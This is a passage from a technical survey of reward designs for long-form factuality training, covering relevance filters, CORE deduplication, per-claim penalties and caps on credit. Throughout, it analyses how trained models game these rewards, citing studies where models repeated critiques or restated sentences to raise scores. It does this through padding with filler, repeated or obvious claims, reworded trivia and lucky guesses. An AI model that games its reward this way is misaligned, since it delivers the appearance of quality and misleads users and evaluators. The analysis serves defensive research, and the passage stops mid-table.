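The choice of measurements may matter as much. In the full-length study, adding the term changed precision by only 1.6 points and supported claims by 1.0. The benefit appeared in the win rate, which Amatya and colleagues report only for the second run, so their comparison could have missed an effect as large as the full-length study's. The filler counts are more informative. They are slightly lower with the term, but one pair of runs can't establish such a small difference.

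The case for the added term therefore rests mainly on Chen and colleagues' ablation.

### Requiring a minimum level of relevance

When a reward is a sum of terms, a model can score lower on one term and make up the loss on another. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes this problem for rewards that favor brevity, where a shorter answer can score higher overall even if its quality drops slightly. Making quality a condition for the brevity reward prevents the model from trading quality for brevity.

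*Think Through Uncertainty* applies a similar condition to relevance. In its last training stage, each supported claim adds 0.4 and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6, but only if the answer scores above 0.7 on relevance and on two other checks. Otherwise the whole answer gets −1.

The table applies several designs to the answer with 10 supported claims out of 15, assuming the judge would certainly approve the answer without padding.

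| Reward | No padding | Ten fillers, judge approves | Ten fillers, judge objects | Padding pays if the chance of approval is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed precision plus 0.1 for approval | 0.725 | 0.869 | 0.769 | 0 |
| Smoothed precision, or −1 without approval | 0.625 | 0.769 | −1 | 92% |
| Smoothed precision, or 0 without approval | 0.625 | 0.769 | 0 | 81% |
| Sum over claims, or −1 without approval | 1.0 | 5.0 | −1 | 33% |

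With the added term, padding raises the reward even if the judge is certain to object. A minimum score works much better with smoothed precision, because smoothed precision can't exceed 1 and padding can't raise it enough to justify a serious risk of failing. A sum over claims has no upper limit, so padding increases the expected reward until the judge objects two thirds of the time.

The −1 given to answers that fail the relevance check can also reward irrelevance. If only 7 of an answer's 15 claims are supported, the claims total −2, so under the published formula the answer would score higher by failing the check. Giving a failed answer the lower of −1 and its own total would fix this.

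The relevance judge gives only a yes or no, using Chen and colleagues' comparison prompt, although the 0.7 threshold suggests a graded scale. An answer passes only if the judge prefers it to the judge's own answer, so a relevant answer that is slightly worse fails. A wrong verdict changes the reward by 0.1 when relevance is an added term, but by 1.6 under the second design in the table.

The list of claims earns the reward, but the judge reads a more readable answer that a model writes from that list. The prompt tells the model to use only those claims but doesn't require it to use all of them. If the model leaves out a stray fact about the Brooklyn Bridge, the judge never sees it, but the fact still earns 0.4.

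If every answer in a group falls below the minimum score, they all get the same reward and the model can't learn much from them. *Think Through Uncertainty* trains directly for relevance and the other two checks in an earlier stage, before it rewards claims. Relevance improved more than the other two, according to the same model that judges relevance in the reward. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.7% on LongFact and from 51.5% to 49.2% on biographies. Dropping some easy, off-topic claims would produce this pattern, though changes this small could be due to chance. The relevance results come from before the stage that rewards claims, so they don't show whether the minimum score prevented padding in that stage.

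A designer who has a graded relevance score can multiply it by the factuality score, which avoids a sudden drop at a threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that multiplication controlled length without lowering the task reward. In the worked example, multiplying by relevance would make padding lower the combined reward once the relevance score fell by more than 19%. Multiplication is weakest on the questions where padding raises the factuality score most. For an answer with 2 supported claims out of 15, adding ten fillers would increase the combined reward until relevance fell by 73%.

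### Filtering claims, and what stays in the denominator

A relevance filter labels each claim and gives credit only to the relevant ones. Its effect on padding depends on whether irrelevant claims still count in the denominator. Suppose all 15 original claims are relevant, 10 of them are supported, and the model adds 10 filler claims.

| Treatment of the fillers | Smoothed precision | F1@K with K = 20 |
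|---|---|---|
| Full credit, no filter | 20/26 = 0.769 | 0.889 |
| No credit, but still counted in T | 10/26 = 0.385 | 0.444 |
| Removed from both S and T | 10/16 = 0.625 | 0.571 |

Without padding, the scores are 0.625 and 0.571. Padding therefore lowers the score when the fillers stay in the denominator, but has no effect when they are removed from both counts.

Ignoring filler lets a model pad its answers without risking a lower score, because filler that the filter misses raises the score and filler that it catches leaves the score unchanged. False filler that the filter catches also goes unpenalized. For example, the filter would remove an invented, off-topic fact about the Brooklyn Bridge before it could lower precision.

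When fillers stay in the denominator, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of earning credit is above the current score. Credit now requires both support and a "relevant" label. In the worked example, the threshold is 62.5%, so adding filler is rarely worthwhile. In an answer with 2 supported claims out of 15, the threshold is only 12.5%, and a filter that missed one filler in seven would still reward padding.

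If the filter removes every claim from the Diego Suarez answer, smoothed precision drops from 0.93 to 0, the same score as an honest "I don't know." This removes the reward for padding but doesn't make the honest reply score higher, and if the filter missed a single filler claim, the padded answer would outscore the honest one.

Weights allow finer distinctions than a yes-or-no label. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which is about evaluation, has a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. It rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them into one score. A designer could use such a score as the weight w of a claim in a reward, but would again have to choose the denominator:

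- If w replaces 1 in both counts, every supported claim with a weight above 0 still raises the score unless the score is already 1. Low weights only make the gain smaller.
- If w applies only to the credit, a supported claim raises the score only when w is above the current score. A background fact with a weight of 0.5 would then lower a score of 0.625 but raise a score of 0.4.

It is also unclear how to set the weights. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues for weighting claims because scores on existing metrics barely change when there are errors in key information. It does not settle where the weights should come from, but suggests that they may depend on users' preferences and the type of question.

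*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a training reward that weights each claim by its highest semantic similarity to any sentence in the response. The weight therefore measures how central a claim is to the answer, not to the question. In the Leon Wildes answer, facts about immigration law would get high weights because most of the answer is about that subject. The medical reward uses these weights in a penalty for factual errors, and a separate task reward determines how strongly that penalty applies. The weights wouldn't keep the model on task by themselves, though this arrangement may.

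### How accurate the relevance labels are

Amatya and colleagues used a filter to rescore answers, not to train a model. Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the models that write long answers. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward fell from the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact (62.4%) to tied for lowest among these models (47.1%).

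Irrelevant claims appear to have stayed in the score's denominator. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model made an average of 29.4 claims per answer, of which 19.9 were supported and 15.9 were both supported and relevant. Removing the four supported but irrelevant claims from the numerator alone lowers the ratio of these averages by about 14 points, close to the reported drop of 12.7. Removing them from the denominator as well would lower it by at most about 5. Using this score as a reward would therefore penalize filler.

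Used as a reward, the filter would also penalize useful claims. In the audit, annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals, though they agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim. Amatya's team therefore treats the drops in precision as upper bounds. If 45% of the removals were mistakes, the true drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact.

The same rates give a rough idea of how the filter would perform in a reward. Applied to the untrained model's answers, it would wrongly deny credit to about 5% of supported claims on biographies and 9% on Alpaca-Fact, and it would catch about 90% of the real filler. These estimates assume the error rates are the same for both kinds of prompt, which the audit doesn't establish. They also describe a model that hasn't been trained against the filter, and training would favor whatever filler tends to get past it.

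### What labeling errors would teach a model

When irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, wrongly removing a claim lowers the worked example's score by 0.037 instead of raising it by 0.022. A filter that defines relevance as strictly as the audit does is likely to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, whereas random errors would mostly add noise. On the bridge question, it might reject the fact that the deck had rolled in light winds since the opening. The model would then learn to leave out background, even when it helps the reader.

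The model could also learn to reword filler. Any fact about a person's work counts as relevant to a biography, so "garden designers consider the soil" could become "as a garden designer, Diego Suarez considered the soil". The filter would probably keep the new version, even though the reader would still learn nothing about Suarez. The verifier might accept it too, as it accepted the claim that Mindy Smith performs at festivals across the country.

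One compromise is to count each irrelevant claim as half a claim in the denominator. In the worked example, a supported claim would then need about a 46% chance of being labeled "relevant" to be worth adding, instead of 62.5%. Adding context that gets the label half the time would slightly raise the expected score, while adding filler that the filter labels irrelevant nine times out of ten would still lower it. This is only a calculation, and it would need to be tested in a training run.

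### The dispute over SAFE's relevance check

Song and colleagues had objected to relevance checks two years earlier, when they left SAFE's check out of VeriScore. When they ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the check discarded 11% of 211 claims. Of the discarded claims, 58% were relevant and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all, so the check removed no real claims that were off topic.

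Song and colleagues' main example is a question about how the most beautiful castles looked inside. A human answer mentions Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE's relevance check rejected the claim that the castle was built from 1232 to 1239. They call this a mistake because the claim points to a castle that helps answer the question. But the dates don't describe the interior, so a strict reader could reasonably agree with SAFE.

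SAFE's designers justified the relevance check with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and answers that the Nile is in Egypt. Song's team replied that they never saw such behavior, but the models they tested had not been trained to maximize VeriScore. Chen and colleagues saw an answer drift off topic once the score became part of a reward, and Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore gives such answers full credit for their filler.

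Both sides are partly right. The two audits used different checkers, and about half of the removals were wrong in each, although Song's team examined only about 23 removed claims. But leaving out the relevance check lets filler raise the score. This does limited harm when the score is used to compare ordinary models and much more when it is used as a reward, because training reinforces whatever earns credit.

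Another objection was the amount of labeling required, which matters more in training. A run with four answers to each of 4,000 questions, and about 40 claims per answer, needs 640,000 relevance labels. Labeling all the claims in an answer together would require only 16,000 model calls, and would let the labeler see when a general statement supports the explanation that follows it.

### Giving each sentence its own credit

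Even a perfect filter has limited effect if GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. An answer with two filler claims can still score highest in its group, and training then makes those claims more likely along with the rest of the answer.

Pham and colleagues avoid this by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it isn't copied, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the retrieved passages. The method compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the group. A sentence that fails any test gets the group's lowest advantage, however good the rest of its answer is. In one of their examples, ordinary GRPO would have reinforced all three sentences of an answer, including a copied one and a vacuous one, while the new method reinforced only the third.

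Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the method lowered the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by 46%. Two model judges rated the trained model's answers about as highly as the untrained model's, and higher than those from every other training method tested. This is good evidence that a filter can work inside a training reward.

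None of the three tests checks relevance. If a retrieved passage mentions the Brooklyn Bridge, a sentence about that bridge in the model's own words can earn full credit in an answer about the Tacoma Narrows. A designer could add relevance as a fourth test, but wrong labels would then do more damage. Suppose 60% of the sentences in a group earn full credit and the rest earn none. A good sentence that the filter wrongly rejects would get an advantage of −1.22 instead of +0.82, so training would directly discourage it.

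## Removing repeated claims and discounting obvious ones

A relevance filter compares each claim with the question, so it lets through a relevant fact stated five times, or one that is true of everybody. Catching these requires comparing claims with each other and with what a reader would already assume. CORE, a method by Jiang and colleagues, makes both comparisons and passes only a selected set of claims to the verifier. It works with any extractor.

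### How CORE selects claims

CORE uses a small language model to test whether one statement entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The selection takes four steps.

1. Compare each claim with the sentence it came from. If the claim doesn't follow from the sentence, the extractor probably made it up. The user sets the minimum share of selected claims that must pass this test.
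2. Compare every claim with every other claim, in both directions. If either one entails the other, the selected set can include only one of them.
3. Weight each claim by how surprising it is. This requires a list of bleached claims for the category. Another model estimates the probability P that the claim is true given a bleached claim, and the weight is −log P.
4. Choose the set with the greatest total weight that satisfies both rules.

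CORE selects claims to maximize the sum of w_i·x_i, where w_i is the weight of claim i, and x_i is 1 if the claim is selected and 0 otherwise. The constraint x_i + x_j ≤ 1 prevents it from selecting both claims i and j when either entails the other.

The list of bleached claims for biographies has nine entries, including "X is a person", "X is famous" and "somebody knows X". For each claim it scores, CORE uses the entry that makes that claim most likely, then subtracts a small constant ε from the claim's weight. A claim that is almost certain in advance gets a negative weight and is dropped. An extra entailment check is meant to exclude any claim that follows from a bleached one. The formula for this check in the paper's appendix appears to be reversed, since it keeps those claims and excludes the others, so the description in the text is a better guide for reimplementing CORE.

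Weighting claims by surprise makes CORE select the most specific of the four overlapping claims about Michael Collins. With equal weights, it could select any of them, including "he was a pilot". The weights also counter answers that hide ignorance by asserting every alternative. If an answer includes both "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails", one of the two claims will pass. CORE instead selects the combined claim, that the coin landed both ways, which scores 0.

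The weights affect only the selection. Each selected claim then counts once, however surprising it is.

### Six claims by hand

Suppose an answer about Edith Garrow, an invented engineer, yields the six claims below. The probabilities are also invented, and ε is 0.05.

| Claim | Probability given generic facts | Weight | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Garrow designed the Marrow Point lighthouse in 1904 | 0.1% | 6.86 | Yes |
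| 2. Garrow designed the Marrow Point lighthouse | 0.2% | 6.16 | No, claim 1 entails it |
| 3. Garrow designed a lighthouse | 1% | 4.56 | No, claim 1 entails it |
| 4. Garrow had certain abilities | 99% | −0.04 | No, too obvious |
| 5. Garrow trained in Hamburg | 2% | 3.86 | Yes |
| 6. Garrow died in 1931 | 1% | 4.56 | Yes |

CORE can select only one of the first three claims. The total weight is 15.28 with claim 1, 14.58 with claim 2 and 12.98 with claim 3, so it selects claim 1.

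If search results support all six claims, smoothed precision, S/(T+1), is 6/7 (0.857) without CORE. With CORE, the two repeats and the obvious claim add nothing, so the score is 3/4 (0.75), the same as for an answer that makes only the three selected claims.

If the lighthouse dates from 1906, claim 1 fails and the other five pass, so the score without CORE is still 0.714. With CORE it is 0.50, because the only claim about the lighthouse that CORE selects has the wrong year.

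This exposes the mistake, but it could discourage precision in training. If the model leaves out the year, CORE selects claim 2 and the score is 0.75. Adding the correct year leaves the score at 0.75 and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.50, so the model gains nothing by including the year. A designer could fix that by giving more credit to surprising claims, but that creates other problems.

### How well CORE resists padding

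Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to write in two styles, one full of obvious facts and one full of repeated claims, and scored its answers with and without CORE. The table gives factual precision in percent, with the CORE score after the arrow.

| Topic and scorer | Ordinary answers | Obvious facts | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
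| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

Without CORE, both bad styles scored higher than ordinary answers on every topic. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% on biographies by stating the obvious, and CORE reduced that to 0.7%.

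In another test, the team replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary answers with false ones, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. Fewer than ten such sentences were usually enough to raise the FActScore above that of the original, accurate answer. With CORE, the falsified answers never scored higher than the originals.

These are all tests of CORE as an evaluation metric. The two padding styles came from imitating examples, so the results don't show what a model would learn to write if CORE were part of its reward. Jiang and colleagues recommend CORE especially where models can optimize against a metric, but they didn't train a model with CORE as a reward. Two later studies also used it only for evaluation.

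In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied CORE to biographies from 12 language models. CORE cut the average number of claims from 43.5 to 24.0 but lowered the FActScore only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The removed claims were therefore about as accurate as the rest, as expected for models that hadn't been trained on the score.

The effect on rewards that count claims would be much larger. With these averages, F1@K at K = 20 would fall from about 0.45 to 0.35. A designer who adds deduplication therefore needs to recalculate K from deduplicated counts, or the change will itself reward longer answers.

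Wanner's team also found that extractors create repeats when they add context so that each claim can be understood on its own. For example, two sentences about Quentin Tarantino's films can both yield the claim that he is an American filmmaker. When the team added context to sentences before splitting them, CORE lowered the score by 3.7 points, its largest effect in the study. CORE still missed some repeats, including several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper". *TriQua* (2026) found that counting each repeated fact only once brought automatic scores closer to human ones on 157 ChatGPT biographies.

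CORE can also remove too much. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) labeled 39 claims from three medical answers by hand. CORE removed both of the redundant claims, but also 9 of the 28 valid ones. Other claims may have implied some of those nine, and three answers are a very small sample. But on a larger set of answers from Yahoo, CORE raised the share with no claims from 10% to 27%. Answers with no claims would score 0 under smoothed precision.

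Comparing every pair of claims in a 40-claim answer takes 1,560 entailment tests, counting both directions, so a run with 16,000 such answers needs about 25 million. A small model can run these tests, and removing the repeated claims leaves the verifier fewer to check. The choice of entailment model seems to matter little, since scores from the three that Jiang's team compared correlated at 0.98 or higher.

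### Clustering claims in Baichuan-M3

In February 2026, the Baichuan-M3 team put deduplication into a training reward to stop a medical model from lowering its measured error rate by making many correct but low-value statements. *Baichuan-M3* calls this problem "redundancy-induced dilution".

Their program converts each claim and each sentence of the answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It groups claims whose similarity exceeds a threshold and keeps one from each group. The weight w of that claim is its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. The factuality reward is

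R = −(total weight of unsupported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

where "unsupported" includes both refuted and uncertain claims. The best possible value is 0, so this term gives no direct credit for a supported claim. The full reward adds this penalty to a score from a medical rubric. The penalty is almost zero when the rubric score is below 0.75 and reaches nearly full strength above 0.95.

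Supported claims still reduce the penalty by enlarging the denominator. If an answer has 15 equally weighted claims and 10 are supported, R is −0.333.

| Ten supported claims added | R without clustering | R with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of a fact already in the answer | −0.200 | −0.333 |
| Rewordings of one new fact | −0.200 | −0.313 |
| Ten different facts | −0.200 | −0.200 |

Clustering removes nearly all the benefit of repetition but has no effect on varied filler. Filler may even get higher weights than the original claims, because a claim in a short sentence of its own matches that sentence more closely than a claim taken from a long sentence with many facts. If the fillers have a weight of 0.95 and the original claims 0.70, ten varied fillers raise R to −0.175. The model can also use this weighting to reduce the penalty for a mistake by putting it in a long sentence.

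Similarity is also a less exact test than entailment. The paper warns that its cache of earlier verdicts can confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage. Clustering compares vectors in a similar way, so it could group "take 10 mg" with "take 100 mg". If the program kept only the correct dose, the wrong one would not be penalized. An entailment test should keep both claims, since neither implies the other.

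Clustering by entailment has a different weakness, because it can group claims that state different facts. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses it to measure how much an extractor's claims overlap, putting two claims together if either entails the other. But "she speaks French and German" entails both "she speaks French" and "she speaks German", so all three would fall into one cluster. A reward that kept one claim per cluster might then keep only "she speaks French". CORE's rule would allow both of the shorter claims, because neither entails the other.

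No published result isolates the effect of clustering in Baichuan-M3. The final model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a version trained without the factuality reward. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.7% to 2.5%, and the share of uncertain ones from 3.6% to 2.1%.

An ablation compared the full method with a plain penalty for the share of unsupported claims. Both reduced errors about equally, but the plain penalty severely lowered the HealthBench score. The full method adds clustering, weighting and the adjustable penalty all at once, so the ablation doesn't separate their effects. The adjustable penalty is the most likely reason for the better HealthBench score, because it directly protects the model's medical performance. The paper doesn't report how many repeated or low-value claims the models made.

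### Cheaper penalties for repetition

The simplest defense is to instruct the judge to look for repeats. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that match human ones. A recall reward led the model to write far too many critiques. An F1 reward worked for longer, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward rose while its final judgments got worse. The team then changed the judge's prompt so that the judge first checks for repeated arguments. They don't report how much this helped.

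Another option is to compare sentences, which avoids extracting claims. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, did this with small models that reason before answering questions about a text. If the final answer is correct, each reasoning sentence earns 1 when a checker finds it faithful to the text and −1 otherwise. The models learned to repeat faithful sentences that added nothing. When asked which of two films had the director born earlier, one model kept restating who directed each film but never said which director was older.

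The team's method, FaithRL, compares each new sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence is faithful, it counts as redundant. The first repeat of a given sentence gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, the second gets 0.6, and so on down to 0. Training therefore still reinforces a first repeat if the group's average is below 0.8.

Removing this penalty lowered average accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1% and average faithfulness from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing FaithRL's simpler penalty for reusing the same sequences of words had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 54.7% and faithfulness to 74.1%. For these small models, repeating the same words seems to have been a bigger problem than repeating a claim in different words. The similarity comparisons took about 15% of the training time.

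Both kinds of penalty can be unfair to long answers. An earlier version of FaithRL penalized a sentence for every previous sentence that it resembled. Among reasoning sequences that triggered a penalty, this version was harsher than the final one in 21% overall and in 71% of those over 500 tokens. If five sentences all resemble one another, the earlier version counts ten repeats, while the final version counts as few as four penalty steps if each sentence is closest to the one just before it. The final version is fairer to a long argument that keeps returning to its subject, but it also lets a model reduce its penalty by rewording its latest sentence each time.

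Counting repeated word sequences has a similar bias. The share of repeated sequences tends to be higher in longer texts, because names and common phrases recur. An explanation of the bridge collapse, for example, has to mention the deck, the wind and the twisting several times. A fixed limit on the share of repeats would therefore affect a thorough explanation more than a short one. Measures of sentence similarity can also penalize sentences that have the same pattern but different meanings, such as "the deck was 39 feet wide" and "the deck was 8 feet deep".

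For factual answers, counting a repeated claim once is safer than penalizing the repetition, because a good answer may repeat a warning or end with a short summary.

### Varied trivia

Deduplication has no effect on the eight-sentence answer about Tacoma, steel and other bridges, because none of its sentences implies another. A model trained with deduplication could stop repeating claims and add varied trivia instead.

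*AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a study of models that describe the emotions in a video, found a similar problem. The metric ignored synonyms, so adding them didn't change the score. The model still learned to write long lists of emotion words, because each word with a different meaning was another chance to match the correct answer. The researchers had to add a penalty for length.

Discounting obvious claims doesn't prevent off-topic padding either. "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883" is very surprising if you know only that something is a bridge, so it would get a high surprise weight even though it doesn't help explain why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed.

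### When surprise earns credit

CORE counts every selected claim equally, but a designer who wanted to encourage detail might credit each supported claim with its surprise weight. The best padding would then be obscure facts that are easy to look up. Suppose an answer has 15 claims with a weight of 2 each, 10 of them supported, and the score is the supported share of the total weight. Adding a true claim with a weight of 1 raises the score by 0.011, while adding one with a weight of 6 raises it by 0.056.

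If the reward simply adds up the weights of supported claims, it also encourages guessing. A random guess at an exact birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so that claim has a weight of 5.9. A guess at the season of birth has a 1 in 4 chance, which gives a weight of 1.4. If the model thinks it has a 30% chance of getting the date right and a 60% chance of getting the season right, the date adds 1.8 to the reward on average and the season adds 0.8. The reward therefore favors stating a date that is probably wrong. Dividing the sum by the total weight of all claims prevents this, because a claim then raises the expected score only if its chance of support is above the current score.

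Predictable claims can also be useful. For example, a patient may need to be told to see a doctor if symptoms get worse. This may partly explain why CORE lowered the scores of ordinary medical answers by 12 points.

A better way to reward detail is to reward it only when it is about what was asked. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) trains models to prefer the more informative of several correct answers. For example, "Honolulu, Hawaii" is a better answer than "the United States" when the question is where Barack Obama was born. The paper reports that both informativeness and factuality improved. This method gives models no reason to add unrelated facts, but it works best for questions whose correct answers can be ranked by detail.

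*Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) tests usefulness more directly, though for models that predict what happens next in an environment. Its reward penalizes facts that entail or contradict one another. It also rewards the share of facts that are necessary, measured by removing each fact in turn and checking whether the model's prediction changes. This resembles the deletion test for padding, but the paper warns that a fact may matter later even if removing it changes nothing now. Applying the test to a written answer would also require deciding what the reader needs to understand.

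### Noise in the claim list

Deduplication can make scores more stable. If the extractor splits the Collins sentence into four claims in one run and leaves it whole in the next, CORE counts one claim both times.

But each selected claim affects the score more with CORE. Suppose a second run on the Garrow example with the wrong year fails to extract claim 1. CORE then selects claim 2, and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Without CORE, it would rise only from 0.71 to 0.83. A difference like this could determine which answer in a GRPO group training favors.

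Small extractors probably make this noise worse. The one Baichuan-M3 uses during training found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and 46% of its own claims weren't on GPT-5's list. A designer can estimate the noise by extracting, deduplicating and scoring the same answers twice, then comparing the score differences between the two runs with the usual score gaps between answers in a group.

### Combining surprise with relevance

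Jiang and colleagues propose multiplying each claim's surprise weight by a relevance label. The label is 1 if a model judges the claim's original sentence relevant and 0 if not. An unrelated date then gets a weight of 0, however surprising it is. They don't compare results with and without the label, so its contribution is unknown.

CORE subtracts ε before multiplying, so an irrelevant claim gets a weight of exactly 0, and a reward based on CORE would not discourage it. Subtracting ε after multiplying would fix this. CORE also removes claims from both S and T, so irrelevant claims would carry no penalty unless a designer kept them in T.

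Some padding would still pass both checks. "As a garden designer, Diego Suarez considered the soil" counts as relevant to a biography, and it is surprising if you know only that Suarez is a person. Adding "X is a garden designer" to the bleached list for that question would make the claim much more predictable. But CORE keeps any claim with a weight above 0 if it doesn't conflict with another. A claim that is 80% likely to be true has a weight of 0.22, so an ε of 0.05 wouldn't exclude it. Raising ε to 0.5 would exclude every claim that is more than about 61% likely to be true, including predictable advice that a reader might need.

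## Making extra claims cost something, or pay nothing

Relevance filters and deduplication both need a model to judge the content of each claim. A designer can avoid those judgments by having the reward subtract a fixed penalty for each claim, limit how many claims earn credit, or grade the whole answer as a single pass or fail. These defenses are simpler, but they treat an off-topic fact about the Brooklyn Bridge the same as an explanation of why the Tacoma Narrows deck twisted.

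### A fixed cost per claim

In its last training stage, *Think Through Uncertainty* gives an answer that meets its minimum scores for relevance and two other checks the reward

R = Σ(z − ε) = S − εT

where z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and ε is the cost of making a claim. The main experiments set ε to 0.6.

A claim with probability q of being supported adds q − 0.6 on average, so it is worth adding only if q is above 60%. This threshold applies to every answer, so it deters guessing much better than smoothed precision does. Under smoothed precision, the threshold is the answer's current score, which can be very low when the model knows little.

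It doesn't deter filler. A trivially true claim earns 1 and costs 0.6, for a gain of 0.4, and the eightieth such claim gains as much as the first. The training prompt in the paper includes a sample answer about the Haymarket Riot, with a confidence for each claim. If those confidences were accurate, four of the claims would earn the following:

| Claim | Confidence | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Police killed two demonstrators the day before | 0.40 | −0.20 |
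| Police killed several demonstrators the day before | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Common estimates put attendance at 1,500 to 3,000 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Estimates of attendance vary widely | 0.99 | +0.39 |

The vaguer claim earns more in both pairs. That is reasonable for the deaths, where the exact number is in doubt, but a reader would probably rather have the attendance figures than hear that estimates vary.

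Raising the penalty doesn't fix this, because it subtracts the same amount for every claim. The next table uses the earlier example of 15 claims, 10 of them supported. The last column is for a relevant but difficult claim with a 70% chance of being supported.

| ε | Reward before padding | After ten fillers | Gain from the difficult claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | +0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | +0.10 |
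| 0.8 | −2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | −5 | −5 | −0.30 |

If the penalty per claim is high enough to make filler worthless, no claim is worth making. At a penalty of 0.8, the unpadded answer already scores below −1, which is the score for failing the relevance check.

According to the paper, the penalty on extra claims encourages claims that are accurate and necessary, but the formula only rewards accuracy. The relevance check therefore has to ensure that claims are necessary, and the paper warns that without a relevance constraint the model may produce correct but irrelevant statements.

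Another bonus in the reward can cancel the per-claim penalty. To train the model to estimate its own certainty, the researchers tried adding 1 − (z − p)² for each claim, where p is the model's stated confidence. If ε was still 0.6, a false claim with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model would gain reward even by adding claims it rated as certainly false. The model didn't do this on a large scale. It gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9, and its accuracy on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause errors, was 82% to 84%.

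### What the cost achieved in training

The final method trains confidence separately, before it applies the per-claim cost. These are the accuracies, in percent, after each stage for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| After this stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for relevance and the other checks | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| Training for accurate confidence | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
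| Training with the per-claim cost | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |

The last stage added only 0.4 to 1.9 points. Most of the improvement came from the confidence stage, probably because the final answer leaves out claims with a confidence below 0.8. That filter has the same weakness as the penalty for extra claims, since a model assigns its highest confidence to generalities.

The paper reports recall on FactRBench rather than claim counts. FactRBench lists reference facts for each question, and the trained model's recall is competitive with the untrained model's. Filler doesn't match anything on such a list, so this is decent evidence that the method kept most of the useful content, but recall doesn't measure how much filler the answers also contain. The supervised stage may have encouraged long answers, because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept the longest one in the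 right format.

They also compared costs from 0 to 1. A cost of 0.6 gave the best overall combinations of accuracy and recall, while 1.0 made the model too cautious and lowered recall, as the formula predicts.

### Credit that shrinks or stops

A reward can give less credit for each additional claim instead of penalizing it. The logarithmic detail term does this but has no upper limit. F1@K caps only recall, which can't rise once S reaches K.

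Suppose an answer has 20 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and K is 20, so recall is already 1.

| Fillers added | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.857 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.923 |

The cap stops recall from rewarding volume, but the fillers still raise precision by making the ten errors a smaller share of the claims. Ten fillers add 0.057 here, compared with 0.317 in the worked example, where S started at 10.

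A designer could also count at most K supported claims when computing precision. With S supported and U unsupported claims, precision would be min(S, K)/(min(S, K) + U). In this example, it would stay at 0.667 however many filler claims the model added, and the model could raise it only by removing errors. This is a calculation and would need testing in a training run.

Neither cap affects filler below K, which is a problem when a question needs fewer than K claims. If five claims fully explain the bridge collapse and an answer makes only those five, its F1@20 is 0.4. Adding fifteen filler claims raises it to 1.0. With K at 5, the answer scores 1.0 without filler, and adding filler doesn't raise the score. A separate K for each question would work better, but someone would have to estimate how many claims each question needs.

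Both kinds of shrinking credit also give a large reward for filler in an otherwise empty answer, such as the Diego Suarez biography. The first five supported claims add 1.79 to log(1+S), while five more in an answer that already has 30 add only 0.15.

*FactAlign* trains with a K of 100. Amatya and colleagues compared its released model with the model it started from on 190 prompts. Claims per answer barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.2, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. So even a cap well above the usual number of claims doesn't have to produce longer answers, though these counts don't measure whether the new supported claims were relevant.

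Their own attempt to retrain a smaller model went differently. Answers shrank from 705 words to 593, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, so the number of claims per answer rose from roughly 54 to 59. Few answers can have been near the cap, although one had 253 claims. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. They left out the general training data that the original method mixes in, so the method itself may not have caused these results.

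### How much the choice of K matters

K is usually a median from a pool of models. Amatya's team scored the same biographies with K values from five pools. The trained model here is the one they first trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, without its relevance term.

| Pool that set K | K | Untrained model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
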